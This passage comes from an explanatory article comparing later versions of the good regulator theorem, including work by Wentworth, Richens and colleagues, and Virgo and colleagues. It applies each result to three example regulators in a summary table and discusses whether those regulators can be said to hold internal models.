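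The beliefs that the theorem attributes to a regulator may be trivial even when regulation succeeds. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open but has only one inner state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the environment is. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the attributed beliefs would change as the investigation progressed. Virgo and colleagues use this range to explain why the simple creatures of Artificial Life seem to manage without models. The researchers do not yet have a measure of how trivial a given model is.

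The observer has a larger role than in the other theorems, deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins, what counts as success and which set R to use. Different choices lead to different beliefs, so Virgo and colleagues admit that one could also describe their agents as "being" models in Seth and Tsakiris's terms. They add that the choices aren't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

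The theorem covers every good regulator, including those with imperfect sensors, but it doesn't show that the regulator contains any particular model. Its proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that the agent never leaves the good set, which few real regulators could achieve.

### The three test cases

The table applies each result to the three regulators:

| Result | (r4, r4, r4), constant and successful | (r1, r2, r2), right for one task | (r2, r1, r1), fails |
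|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 definition | a model | a model | a model |
| Wentworth's final version | needs no memory | needs to remember only whether the state is s1 | not covered |
| Internal model principle | not covered, as there is no error to remove | not covered, as it reads the state and not the error | not covered |
| Richens and Everitt | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Richens and colleagues | no transition model recoverable | no transition model recoverable | no transition model recoverable |
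| Virgo and colleagues | has a trivial model | has a coarse model | has no model that fits the goal |

No later result treats the three regulators alike merely because they are deterministic. Most exclude the constant regulator by assuming a harder problem, in which no single response always works. Virgo and colleagues include the constant regulator and accept that its model is empty.

The regulator (r1, r2, r2) perfectly regulates the system it was built for, yet only Virgo and colleagues attribute a model to it, and that model only distinguishes s1 from the other two states. The other theorems imply more only when the regulator has more to do. If it must wait before acting and may face any of several tasks, it must store more information, by Wentworth's theorem. Richens and colleagues can recover the transition probabilities from a regulator's choices if it must pursue long sequences of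 goals in a changing system.

Like the original theorem, the later theorems assume that the regulator succeeds, so they offer no general test for whether a poor regulator has a model. A controller can contain the right internal model and still overreact, and an agent can understand its environment well but plan badly. Even Virgo and colleagues' verdict on the failing regulator (r2, r1, r1) depends on the goal. For an observer who wants to avoid outcome a, it is a good regulator and has a model.
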